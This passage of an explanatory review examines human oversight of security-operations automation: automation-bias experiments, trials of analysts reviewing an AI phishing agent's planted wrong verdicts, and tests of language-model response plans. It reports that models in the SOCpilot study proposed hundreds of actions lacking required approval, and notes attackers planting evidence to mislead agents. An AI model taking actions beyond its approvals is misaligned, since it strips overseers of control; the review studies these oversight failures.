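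The researchers then separately analysed six experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also recommends or takes an action. In these experiments, tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that harm is most likely when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. They think this is because people who choose actions themselves keep track of the system and so are better prepared to take over.

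The −0.90 warrants some caution because the researchers ran this comparison after seeing the main results. The figures for individual experiments also show that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a separate experiment, found a difference in the same direction on another measure. Responses to a monitoring task were faster when the computer found and identified a target but the pilot controlled the release of the weapon than under full automation.

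If the boundary is real, an approval gate is on the wrong side of it, because a playbook that displays "Disable this account, yes or no?" has already selected the action. To leave that choice to the analyst, the software would have to present its findings and let the analyst decide what to do.

### When the machine is wrong

When a SOAR platform goes down, the SOC's analysts know they have to work by hand. A wrong verdict is harder to notice because it looks just like a right one.

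Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make with faulty automation. In an error of omission, a person fails to respond to a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an analyst might never open the sign-in log that shows an intruder, because no alert pointed to it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. An analyst who closes a real attack because an agent labeled it harmless makes an error of commission, even though the result is a missed attack.

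Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trace the idea of automation bias to work by Mosier and Skitka in the 1990s. Mosier and Skitka explained errors of commission in two ways. People either do not look for other evidence or give it too little weight. Two experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggested a third explanation.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students learned to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and to repair faults in its oxygen and nitrogen supplies. Fourteen worked by hand throughout, and the other 42 each had one of three aids. The simplest aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the right actions, and the most automated carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. Students could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings on the screen.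 They knew the aid was imperfect, and the researchers had told them to check it.

In routine work, students with an aid diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without one. Students took an average of 21 seconds to reach a correct diagnosis with the most automated aid, and 28 seconds with the other two. All three aids supplied the same diagnosis, so students with the most automated one seem to have accepted it more quickly.

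After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students using it accepted that diagnosis. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The error rate was 43% with the diagnosis alone, 50% with the list of actions and 36% with the most automated aid. These differences were not statistically significant, though with 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The results provide no evidence that leaving the choice of action to a person protects against a wrong diagnosis.

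Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the error had first opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A SOC that logs which evidence an analyst opened before approving an action therefore cannot tell from the log whether the analyst took the evidence in.

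### What experience changes

In the second experiment, 88 students used the most automated aid. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault. Every student later received a wrong diagnosis after a run of either 5 or 20 correct ones. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, 9 accepted this later diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The length of the run made no significant difference.

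The early failure also made students check more, and they kept doing so while their trust in the aid slowly recovered. Those who had experienced it opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others.

The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had made the final decision, then asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

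Seeing the aid fail seems to have helped more than being warned about it did in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues report a similar result from earlier studies with the same simulator, in which between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to rely on it without checking.

A SOC could copy this by occasionally putting a test alert with a deliberately wrong verdict into the queue, with any response action disconnected. These tests would help keep analysts alert and provide estimates of the error rates used in the threshold rule. For the retailer's order database, suppose that a reviewer misses no real attacks but approves 43% of mistaken isolations, the rate at which students accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment. The threshold for acting first then falls from 60% to 46%. If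 the reviewer approves only 5% of mistaken isolations, the threshold is 59%, almost the same as for a reviewer who makes no errors.

Another proposed remedy is to make the automation explain itself. Slides hosted by NASA recommend transparency to support situation awareness and reduce the effects of a failure. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, although it had too few experiments to rule one out. The looking-but-not-seeing errors are another reason for doubt, since an analyst can also read an explanation without paying attention to it.

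### Losing the skill to take over

At the end of the first experiment, the students worked without any aid. All the groups could still diagnose faults, and they did so faster than at the start. Students whose aid had left the repairs to them had improved with practice at keeping the oxygen level in range during a fault, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs had become slightly worse at it.

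People seem to lose skill at the part of the job that a machine does for them. The statistical evidence for this effect was weak in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, but the students had used the aid for only two hours, and the researchers expect that the effect may be larger over months or years of real work. Analysts who read evidence all day but leave every isolation to a playbook may stay good at triage but forget how to isolate a server by hand or reconnect it. They would then take longer to reverse a mistake, which would do more harm in the meantime.

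Giving operators a veto may help them cope when automation breaks down. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 simulator experiment in which the most automated aid acted by itself unless the operator stopped it. After a breakdown, its users coped better than people whose aid only recommended actions, apparently because they spent more time checking the diagnosis. But they had a fixed interval in which to veto, with little to do except check. A SOC that gives its analysts 30 seconds to veto an action while they handle six other alerts should not expect the same benefit.

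### Do these results hold for experts?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex workplaces. Only four of its 18 experiments included participants who weren't students. The degree of automation did not affect any outcome for air traffic controllers. One group of military personnel did worse at routine work with more automation, and another showed no effect. Only the commercial pilots showed the expected improvement in routine work.

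The pilots are a poor example for this argument because the meta-analysis recorded only their routine performance. Manzey and colleagues describe the rest of that experiment, in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. When the aid gave wrong information, pilots did worse than with no aid. The drop was larger when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying the ice. These were professionals in a realistic simulator, and their results showed both sides of the trade-off.

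The case against the trade-off rests more heavily on nuclear power. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalyses four simulator studies. In one, automation brought a reactor from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with failures. The researchers found 17 moments when operators had probably lost track of events. After experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. In another study, software ran written procedures. Routine work became more efficient, and the degree of automation had no effect on failure handling, situation awareness or workload. However, the participants in that study worked alone, and most were probably engineers rather than licensed operators.

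The most contested study is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). It is relevant to SOCs because its automation ran written procedures, the closest thing in this literature to a playbook. Licensed crews tested a reactor's pressure relief valves while software carried out varying amounts of the procedure. One valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another to compensate. The problem recurred during a later disturbance and again after an automatic shutdown. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the study found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

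Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The valve failed, whereas their hypothesis concerns failures of the automation itself. The situation awareness score measured whether crews knew which readings were important, but a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews it may have been too small to detect an effect. The crews also reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased.

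The exchange continued for several years. The nuclear researchers pointed out that the stuck valve had stopped the automated procedure too, because the next step required the valve to be closed. With data from two more scenarios, they had ample statistical power and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They suggested the crews' complaints might reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation.

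Their answer on statistical power is convincing, but their answer on the type of failure is less so. When a procedure halts at an unmet condition, its user can see that something is wrong, whereas the life-support aid gave no such sign. Both sides may therefore be right about different failures. Trained people may cope well with a playbook that stops halfway and still be misled by an agent that returns a confident, mistaken verdict. A playbook with a faulty rule can mislead them in the same way, because it keeps running with no sign of a problem.

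Jamieson and Skraaning also object that levels of automation are hard to identify in real work. When they tried to classify six realistic reactor scenarios by level, almost any classification was possible, depending on which formula they used. Several airlines wrote policies around a simple hierarchy of levels, then abandoned it because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in different combinations. A SOC with an agent for triage, 40 playbooks and a different gate on each would be similarly hard to classify. Describing who does what for each response action is more useful than giving the SOC an overall level.

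### Too little trust

Reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with the help of a human or an AI adviser. Respondents with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. How far people followed the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

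A SOC analyst who distrusts an agent may refuse to isolate a machine that an intruder is using. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could lead such an analyst to approve too many of the agent's recommendations instead. But their respondents were members of the public answering a survey, and analysts who see hundreds of verdicts from the same agent have a much better basis for judging it.

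### From simulators to the SOC

The habits of attention found in these experiments probably transfer to security analysts. Like the students, analysts check a long series of mostly correct diagnoses while doing other work, and can approve them without reading closely. The exact error rates are much less likely to transfer. The students had a few hours of training, and their first serious test came after 18 correct diagnoses. An analyst may see thousands of correct verdicts before a wrong one, or may work with an agent that errs several times a day, so that its mistakes are constant reminders to check.

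The comparison also favours unaided people more than it would in many SOCs. Almost every student working by hand solved the fault that misled the others, because training had covered every type of fault and they faced only six or seven faults in 40 minutes. A tired analyst with a queue of 300 alerts might do worse alone than with an agent that is sometimes wrong.

The students also got clearer feedback than analysts usually do, because the warning light stayed red when they ordered the wrong repair. When an analyst wrongly closes an alert, it usually disappears from the queue, just as it would after a correct decision. Analysts therefore see few of the failures that made students more careful, which strengthens the case for planting some. The simulator also sounded an alarm for every fault, so these two experiments provide no evidence about attacks that no tool reports.

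Nobody in the life-support simulator was trying to deceive the aid or the student, but an attacker can flood a SOC with harmless alerts to wear analysts down before the real attack, or plant evidence that leads an agent to the wrong verdict. The same evidence may also deceive the analyst who checks it. In the simulator, careful checking worked because the raw readings always contradicted the wrong diagnosis. An analyst's check will work as well only if it includes evidence the attacker could not have planted, such as logs from a machine the intruder has not reached or a phone call to the account's owner.

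## Experiments with security analysts

Researchers have tested far fewer security analysts than students or pilots. Most experiments with analysts measure how much a helpful tool speeds up their work, and only a few test whether analysts catch errors planted in the tool's advice. The first controlled test of SOAR tools took place before vendors sold language-model agents.

### Six SOAR tools on a test network

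The US Navy was considering SOAR software for its SOCs and funded a competition with a $750,000 prize. Bridges and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tested the six finalists. They simulated a small company's network with about 50 virtual machines and a normal set of security tools, and gave each vendor 13 working days to turn written procedures into playbooks. Then 24 people, 21 from four Navy SOCs and three from the laboratory, investigated staged incidents such as an intrusion alert or a suspicious file. A program recorded each person's open window every second, and the researchers graded the tickets (the written records of each investigation) for accuracy and completeness. Most people tried two or three tools, for a total of 68 tests, six of them without a SOAR tool.

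Four of the six tools reduced both investigation time and the number of times analysts switched windows. The other two made little difference. The largest gain was in malware triage, where an analyst looks up a file's reputation and tells the security software what to do with the file. This took about 15 minutes by hand and almost no time with a playbook that ran every step. For the other tasks, Bridges and colleagues report scores from 0 to 1 and no standardised effect sizes, so readers can tell which tools helped but not how many minutes they saved.

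Ticket quality fell with all six SOAR tools, which leaves a worse record for any colleague who takes over the case. People who followed a written procedure by hand produced more accurate and complete tickets than people whose tool filled in part of the ticket. The same tool might fill in a field for one investigation and leave it blank in the next, and the researchers suspect that analysts trusted the tool to have filled it in. More configuration time would probably have fixed some of this, since vendors had only seven days in the test network.

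Analysts also tended to prefer the tools with which they performed slightly worse. The tool they rated highest had poor tickets and middling speed, while the fastest tool got average ratings. Tools whose playbooks looked well set up to the researchers at installation also tended to be less efficient in use. In a survey before the tests, Navy analysts had ranked automation as the feature they wanted most. After using the tools, several worried about having too much of it, and one asked for "a double check option" before a ticket closed.

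The researchers also cut the internet connection and ran a malware playbook on each of the six tools. One tool finished and listed the lookups that had failed. Three stalled, and a cloud-based tool could not start. The sixth finished but returned a wrong result, which is harder for an analyst to notice than a stall.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the Microsoft agent that judges emails reported by employees. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 analysts in the trial came from outside the company. Each judged whether 25 emails were malicious, using a folder of evidence that included screenshots, the text of the message and pictures of the linked pages.

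Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. The 59 in the "blind" group saw emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

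The emails came from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to invent its mistakes. To make the agent appear to have cleared a malicious email, Bono changed the verdict to harmless and attached an explanation suited to a harmless message of the same kind. For example, an email that impersonated Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono also checked that nothing in the false explanation obviously contradicted the email.

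In each queue, the simulated agent judged four malicious and 19 harmless emails correctly, but cleared one malicious email and flagged one harmless email as malicious. It therefore found 80% of the malicious emails, and 80% of its malicious verdicts were right. Bono says these rates are close to Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples. The aware group knew from the instructions that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were correct.

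Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Their pay depended on points and speed, and ranged from $35 for an honest attempt to $85 for the top 10%.

With the agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This assumes that the agent is always right, as it was on the original pool, and that 11.8% of emails are malicious. With a less accurate agent like the simulated one, and 20% of emails malicious, the ratio falls to 3.1. Both figures also assume that the agent closes every email it judges harmless and that analysts read only the rest, which is how Microsoft's product works. In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this automatic closing and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

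Much of the gain is simple arithmetic. If 11.8% of emails are malicious and a perfect agent removes all the others, each email an analyst opens is 8.5 times as likely to be malicious as before. Under the pessimistic assumptions, the factor is 4. The measured gains are smaller partly because analysts in the aware group spent longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9 in the control group. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they must be minutes, since nobody could open a folder of evidence and judge it in two seconds.)

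Bono also concludes that the gain in speed does not reduce protection. The control group found 79% of malicious emails. Analysts working with the agent find 88% if it never errs, but 70% with the simulated agent. Adjusted for analysts' experience, the drop from the control group is 4 percentage points and not statistically significant. This supports the conclusion only weakly, because one of the trial's stated questions was whether detection would stay within about 3 points of manual work. An estimated drop of 4 points does not show that it would, especially since the true drop could easily be larger.

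### How analysts handled the planted errors

Everyone in the trial judged the whole queue, including the emails the product would have closed, so Bono could compare how the aware and control groups judged the same kinds of email.

| Agent's verdict | What the figures count | Saw the verdict | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Analysts who called it malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
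| Malicious, wrong | Analysts who called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Harmless, correct | Analysts who called it harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrong | Analysts who called it harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Analysts who saw a verdict that wrongly judged a malicious email harmless missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those who judged the same kind of email without help. Correct verdicts on harmless emails improved analysts' judgement, since the control group called about a third of harmless emails malicious.

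False alarms made much less difference, and Bono concludes that analysts do not accept verdicts that an email is malicious without scrutiny. The extra time they spent on malicious emails supports this. But each person saw only one false alarm, so the comparison rests on 56 judgements in one group and 52 in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of seeing the verdict runs from 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 25 more, so the trial cannot rule out a substantial tendency to follow false alarms.

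Even if the agent's verdict did not influence the analysts, their review was a poor filter. They approved 54% of the agent's false alarms and rejected 12% of its correct malicious verdicts. The control group did nearly as badly on the false alarms without seeing a verdict, which suggests that those emails looked suspicious. A SOC that adds an approval gate to stop false alarms needs reviewers who can recognise them, not just reviewers who are willing to disagree with the agent.

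The order of the emails may explain some of the 29-point difference for false clearances. In the aware group, the falsely cleared emails always came after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, whereas in the control group they could appear anywhere. Analysts in the aware group may have been tired by then, or a long run of harmless emails may have led them to expect another. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could show how much the order mattered, but Bono leaves that group out when comparing the four kinds of verdict.

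The pay scheme also rewarded agreement. An analyst who accepted every verdict without opening an email would have scored 35 of the 40 points, while the rates in the table imply an average of about 33 for the aware group. Bono had safeguards against bad-faith answers, and analysts averaged two minutes an email, so they clearly did not just click through. Still, they could gain very little by checking a verdict of harmless. Analysts who are accountable for missed attacks might check more carefully.

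Analysts in real SOCs may also question malicious verdicts more readily than harmless ones. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) counts seven tickets in one deployment on which the agent and the analyst flatly disagreed. In all seven, the agent had said malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless.

### Closing harmless emails automatically

Bono argues that analysts gain little by reading emails the agent has cleared, because they usually agree with it. But analysts who saw malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared still caught 54% of them. Under the pessimistic assumptions, automatic closing finds 0.8 × 88%, or about 70%, of malicious emails. Also reading the cleared emails adds 0.2 × 54%, or about 11 percentage points, for a total of 81%, slightly above the control group's 79%.

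A batch of 1,000 reported emails shows how much those 11 points matter. Suppose 200 are malicious, and the agent correctly flags 160 of them and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones. The figures below apply the trial's error rates and times to several ways of dividing the work. They are approximate because Bono did not test each arrangement separately.

| Arrangement | Attacks found | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst hours |
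|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone decides | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| Analysts read only flagged emails | 141 | 22 | 9 |
| Analysts read everything and see all verdicts | 162 | 128 | 33 |
| Analysts read everything, but cleared emails show no verdict | 174 | 288 | 40 |
| Analysts work without the agent | 164 | 285 | 38 |

Reading the cleared emails takes about 24 more hours and finds 21 more attacks, or roughly 70 minutes per attack. If an analyst costs $100 an hour, each attack costs less than $120 to find, which is cheap if even a few of those emails would have led to a stolen password. But analysts would also call another 106 harmless emails malicious, and someone would have to deal with those mistakes. The analysts might also have more urgent work. Bono is right that automatic closing is much more efficient, but the trial does not show that reading the cleared emails adds little protection.

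The agent's miss rate matters a great deal here. If it missed 5% of malicious emails instead of 20%, analysts would spend over four hours on cleared emails for each extra attack they found. Bono tested the agent in 2025, before its general release, and a newer model may miss fewer. A SOC therefore needs to measure the miss rate on its own mail. It could send analysts a random sample of cleared emails with the verdicts hidden, then have a second person check any that they call malicious.

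The planted errors may make human review look better than it is. They were introduced in emails that the agent had originally judged correctly, and 83% of the control group's judgements on those emails were also correct. Malicious emails that fool an agent may be better imitations, which would also fool more people. Genuine misses are also likely to come in groups. If an attacker finds wording that the agent accepts and sends it to 500 employees, the agent may close every report of it. A script could catch this by passing a case to an analyst whenever several employees report similar emails, regardless of the agent's verdicts.

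The first two rows of the table are harder to reconcile with the usual case for human approval. When analysts reviewed the agent's malicious verdicts, they removed 18 false alarms but also rejected 19 real attacks. The trial's scoring penalized a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm, so by that measure the review did more harm than good. It also took nine hours. On the original pool, the agent made no mistakes, so reviewers could only make its results worse.

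Human review of malicious verdicts can still be useful when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. The analysts in the trial did not know the company whose email they were judging, and they could not phone an employee or ask whether a supplier had changed its domain. A SOC's own staff could use such information to correct some of the agent's errors. But when an analyst has only the same evidence as the agent, the analyst's verdict can easily be worse than the agent's. If an action is easy to undo, such as moving an email to a folder from which staff can recover it, it may be better to act at once and let the employee object.

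### Explanations

Nearly half the analysts accepted Microsoft's false clearances, which came with plausible explanations. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested whether some kinds of explanation lead to better decisions than others. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts with AI advice, four with each kind of explanation.

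One kind of explanation showed only how confident the AI was. Another gave two or three sentences of reasoning. A third gave a counterfactual, a different circumstance that would have changed the recommendation. For example, the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. The hybrid showed the confidence level first and let the analyst open the reasoning.

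| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The hybrid and the counterfactual both led to significantly more correct decisions than either the confidence level or the written reasoning alone, but did not differ significantly from each other. Written reasoning was the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Counterfactuals took the most effort, perhaps because people could move sliders to see how different facts would change the recommendation.

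Rajhans, who works for the security software company Palo Alto Networks, treats the results as preliminary because the sample was small. The study had no condition without AI and no separate results for alerts on which the AI was wrong. An explanation could raise overall accuracy by persuading people to accept good advice while making them worse at rejecting bad advice, and that harm would not be visible in these figures. The study's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a high score means that people trusted the AI a lot, whether or not that trust was warranted.

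Even analysts who know their job well may struggle to check an explanation. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases drawn from its own alarms, with no AI advice. The analysts decided correctly whether an alarm was real in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case well. An agent's explanation could be very useful to an analyst who does not know why an alarm fired, but that analyst may have no good way to tell when the explanation is wrong.

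In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants said they would accept output from a less accurate AI if its explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. This is self-reported, but it is consistent with the false clearances in the Microsoft trial, for which Bono had chosen explanations meant to seem relevant.

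Explanations may be more useful if they direct the analyst to a check. An analyst told that "this verdict depends on the supplier having changed its domain last week" can verify the change by phone, whereas "the sender's domain matches the supplier's" encourages agreement. Rajhans's counterfactuals come closest to this, but the participants could only explore the AI's logic and had no outside evidence to consult.

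### Other tests of wrong advice

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people triage simulated alerts with an AI that gave deliberately misleading advice on some of them. People who met an error early tended to remain sceptical and keep checking, even after the AI improved. Those who first saw a run of correct advice often ended up accepting it almost automatically. Participants were also more inclined to accept recommendations worded assertively than hedged ones, including some participants who had previously distrusted the AI.

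The effect of an early error matches what Manzey and colleagues found with the life-support simulator, but this study is only weak evidence for it. Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part or how large the effects were, and not all the participants were analysts. They write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet they compare people who encountered an early error with people who did not, and they do not explain how the two groups arose.

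Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a comparison of master's students with and without a language model. Those with the model did better at routine tasks such as spotting phishing, but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder ones, such as matching defences to advanced attacks. Students who scored low on a test of psychological resilience gained less from the model, and some did worse with it. The Microsoft trial adjusted for experience when comparing the groups' accuracy, but other traits may also matter when a SOC chooses reviewers.

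### What nobody has measured

No analyst in these experiments was asked to approve isolating a machine or disabling an account while an attack was spreading. The malware triage task at Oak Ridge came closest, because analysts told security software how to handle a file, but the researchers did not plant wrong recommendations to see who would carry them out. Analysts in Microsoft's trial lost one point for a false alarm, and nobody in any of the experiments had to weigh a possible intruder against a day of lost orders.

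Other trials have focused on how much AI helps. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, describes an earlier Microsoft trial in which 149 novices worked about 26% faster and 7% more accurately with an AI assistant. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts finished investigations 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately with Dropzone AI's agent. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), they were investigating escalated alerts, where a person has to confirm that an attack is real. This confirmation comes just before containment, but speed and overall accuracy do not measure how often analysts mistake a false alarm for an attack.

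Time pressure could make such mistakes more frequent or more serious. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with advice from an AI. The experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of cases, with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger under time pressure. If analysts behave similarly, a short deadline might not make them approve many more wrong isolations, but it might stop them from noticing that the target is a payroll server rather than a laptop. This is only a guess, because estimating a percentage is very different from deciding whether to isolate a machine.

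*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines a further trial with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners but leaves it to future work, citing limited resources and the need for ethical approval. Even that trial would test triage, not response actions. None of the experiments in this section has compared a script with an agent on the same cases, followed analysts for months, or let an attacker plant evidence to mislead both the agent and its reviewer.

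A useful trial of containment could use about 120 analysts, fewer than Microsoft recruited for its trial of email reading. The analysts would respond to a simulated intruder spreading from machine to machine. One group would approve each recommended isolation, another would have 30 seconds to veto it, and a third would see the evidence and choose a response without a recommendation. One of the recommendations would be to isolate a harmless but important server. If wrong isolations went ahead 50% of the time in one group and 20% in another, about 40 analysts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

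## Testing agents on recorded incidents and simulated networks

Agents are easier to test than analysts. Researchers can give an agent the same incident many times, and wrongly isolating a machine in a test doesn't disrupt anyone's work. Some tests use records of past attacks to see how well an agent investigates and plans. Others use simulated networks, where the agent's actions change what the attacker can do next.

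### Response plans for 200 real incidents

In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) tested whether response plans written by language models comply with an organisation's rules. They used 200 closed incidents from one financial-sector SOC, about three quarters of them malware or "suspicious activity". For each incident, a model received the case details, a sample of the recorded data and a menu of five actions. It returned an ordered list of recommended actions for an analyst to review, and could not carry out any of them.

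| Action | Approval needed | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collect forensic evidence | No | None |
| Isolate a host | Yes | Mandatory if the evidence includes a reverse shell |
| Reset administrators' credentials | No | None |
| Block an outgoing address | No | None |
| Restore a host | Yes | Only after evidence collection |

(A reverse shell is a connection that gives an intruder a command line on the victim's machine.)

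The models were OpenAI's gpt-5.2 and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6. Each planned a response to every incident twice, once with the rules in its instructions and once without, producing 800 plans in total. In both versions, the menu marked which actions needed approval.

| Model and instructions | Plans that broke a rule | Unapproved actions | Share of the analysts' actions that the plans included |
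|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6, no rules | 36% | 73 | 76% |
| claude-sonnet-4-6, with rules | 87% | 182 | 76% |
| gpt-5.2, no rules | 54% | 113 | 81% |
| gpt-5.2, with rules | 47% | 98 | 74% |

Adding the rules made one model slightly more compliant and the other much less. Barbieri and colleagues do not identify the cause. Text about restoring hosts may have made claude-sonnet-4-6 more likely to include a restoration. The plan was also a bare list of actions, so a model could not write "restore this host once a manager agrees". Some of the violations may therefore be reasonable suggestions without their conditions. Whatever the cause, a SOC cannot assume that an agent will follow a rule just because it is in the agent's instructions.

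### A program that checks the plan

Barbieri and colleagues then passed every plan through a deterministic verifier that applies three types of rule. A mandatory rule requires an action when the evidence matches a set pattern, and the verifier adds the action if it is missing. An ordering rule requires one action before another, and the verifier inserts the missing step. An approval rule requires a record that somebody approved the action, and the verifier deletes the action if it finds no record.

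Suppose a plan has a single step, "restore host", and the evidence contains no reverse shell. The verifier finds no mandatory action missing. It then applies the ordering rule and inserts "collect forensic evidence" before the restoration. Finally, it applies the approval rule and deletes the restoration because it finds no approval. The analyst receives a plan to collect evidence, along with a record of both changes and the rule behind each.

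The rules can conflict, because a reverse shell makes isolation mandatory but isolation also needs approval. If the verifier applies them in that order, it will apparently add the isolation and then delete it, just when isolation is most urgent. None of the 200 incidents matched the reverse-shell pattern, so the conflict never arose. A SOC that copied these rules would need to approve that isolation in advance.

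The researchers chose a rule program because its decisions are deterministic and auditable. They had also considered relying on the instructions alone or asking a second language model to judge the plan. The planning models were less consistent than the rule program, and the number of unapproved restorations varied between 422 and 435 across repeated tests even with the temperature set to zero.

In the main run, the verifier removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). None appeared in the records of the analysts who handled the incidents, so removing them brought the plans closer to what the analysts did. For claude-sonnet-4-6 with the rules in its instructions, the share of proposed actions that analysts had also taken rose from 67% to 93%.

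### What the verifier missed

Every violation involved a missing approval. Every plan that restored a host collected evidence first, even when the model had not seen the rules, so none broke the ordering rule. The test is therefore strong evidence that a verifier can block unapproved actions, but the models' plans did not test the other two types of rule. The researchers checked those separately with a larger set of 18 candidate rules, 17 of which took effect on the same incidents.

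By the same measure, the analysts broke no rules, but this is weak evidence about how analysts behave. The researchers had no approval logs. They used keywords to convert each task in the analysts' records into one of the five actions, and took the approvals for isolating hosts from that conversion. The conversion found no restorations in the records, and the data contained no approval for one, so a model's restoration could never count as approved.

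The finding that the verifier removed nothing useful has a similar weakness. The verifier deleted only actions missing from the analysts' records, so the plans' overlap with those records could not fall. If analysts left restoration to another team, or restored machines without recording it, the verifier may have deleted some necessary steps.

The models most often omitted credential resets. The analysts' records contain 191 resets of administrators' credentials. Across the four sets of plans, the models omitted a reset 515 times where the analysts had made one, which is at least two thirds of the opportunities. An omitted reset can leave the intruder a way back in, but the verifier accepted these plans because no rule covered credential resets.

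Those resets may not all have been necessary. There were so many for 200 incidents that resetting credentials may have been a routine step in this SOC. If so, a playbook could include it every time, or a mandatory rule could add it whenever a plan isolates a host. Either would be more reliable than leaving the step to a model, but a broad rule will also reset passwords that the intruder never had.

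A verifier can also send an unapproved action to a person instead of deleting it. The 466 actions would have produced about 58 approval requests per 100 plans, most of them to restore a host. That may be manageable for serious incidents, but a reviewer who sees mostly premature restorations will get used to rejecting them. The verifier could not have prioritised the requests by the machine's importance, because the data reused the incident's severity as a stand-in for it.

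### How well agents investigate

A plan can follow every rule and still be wrong because the agent misunderstood the attack. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 investigations adapted from training exercises for junior analysts. The investigations covered network traffic, copies of machines' memory, malware, logs and phishing, and had 229 questions in total. An agent ran forensic tools and answered one question at a time. The researchers reworded the questions to give less away, for example by asking whether there was any evidence of port scanning (an intruder's search for open services) instead of which address had done the scanning.

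| Model | Investigations with every answer correct (of 25) | Average share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 8 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 81% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 4 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0 | 23% |

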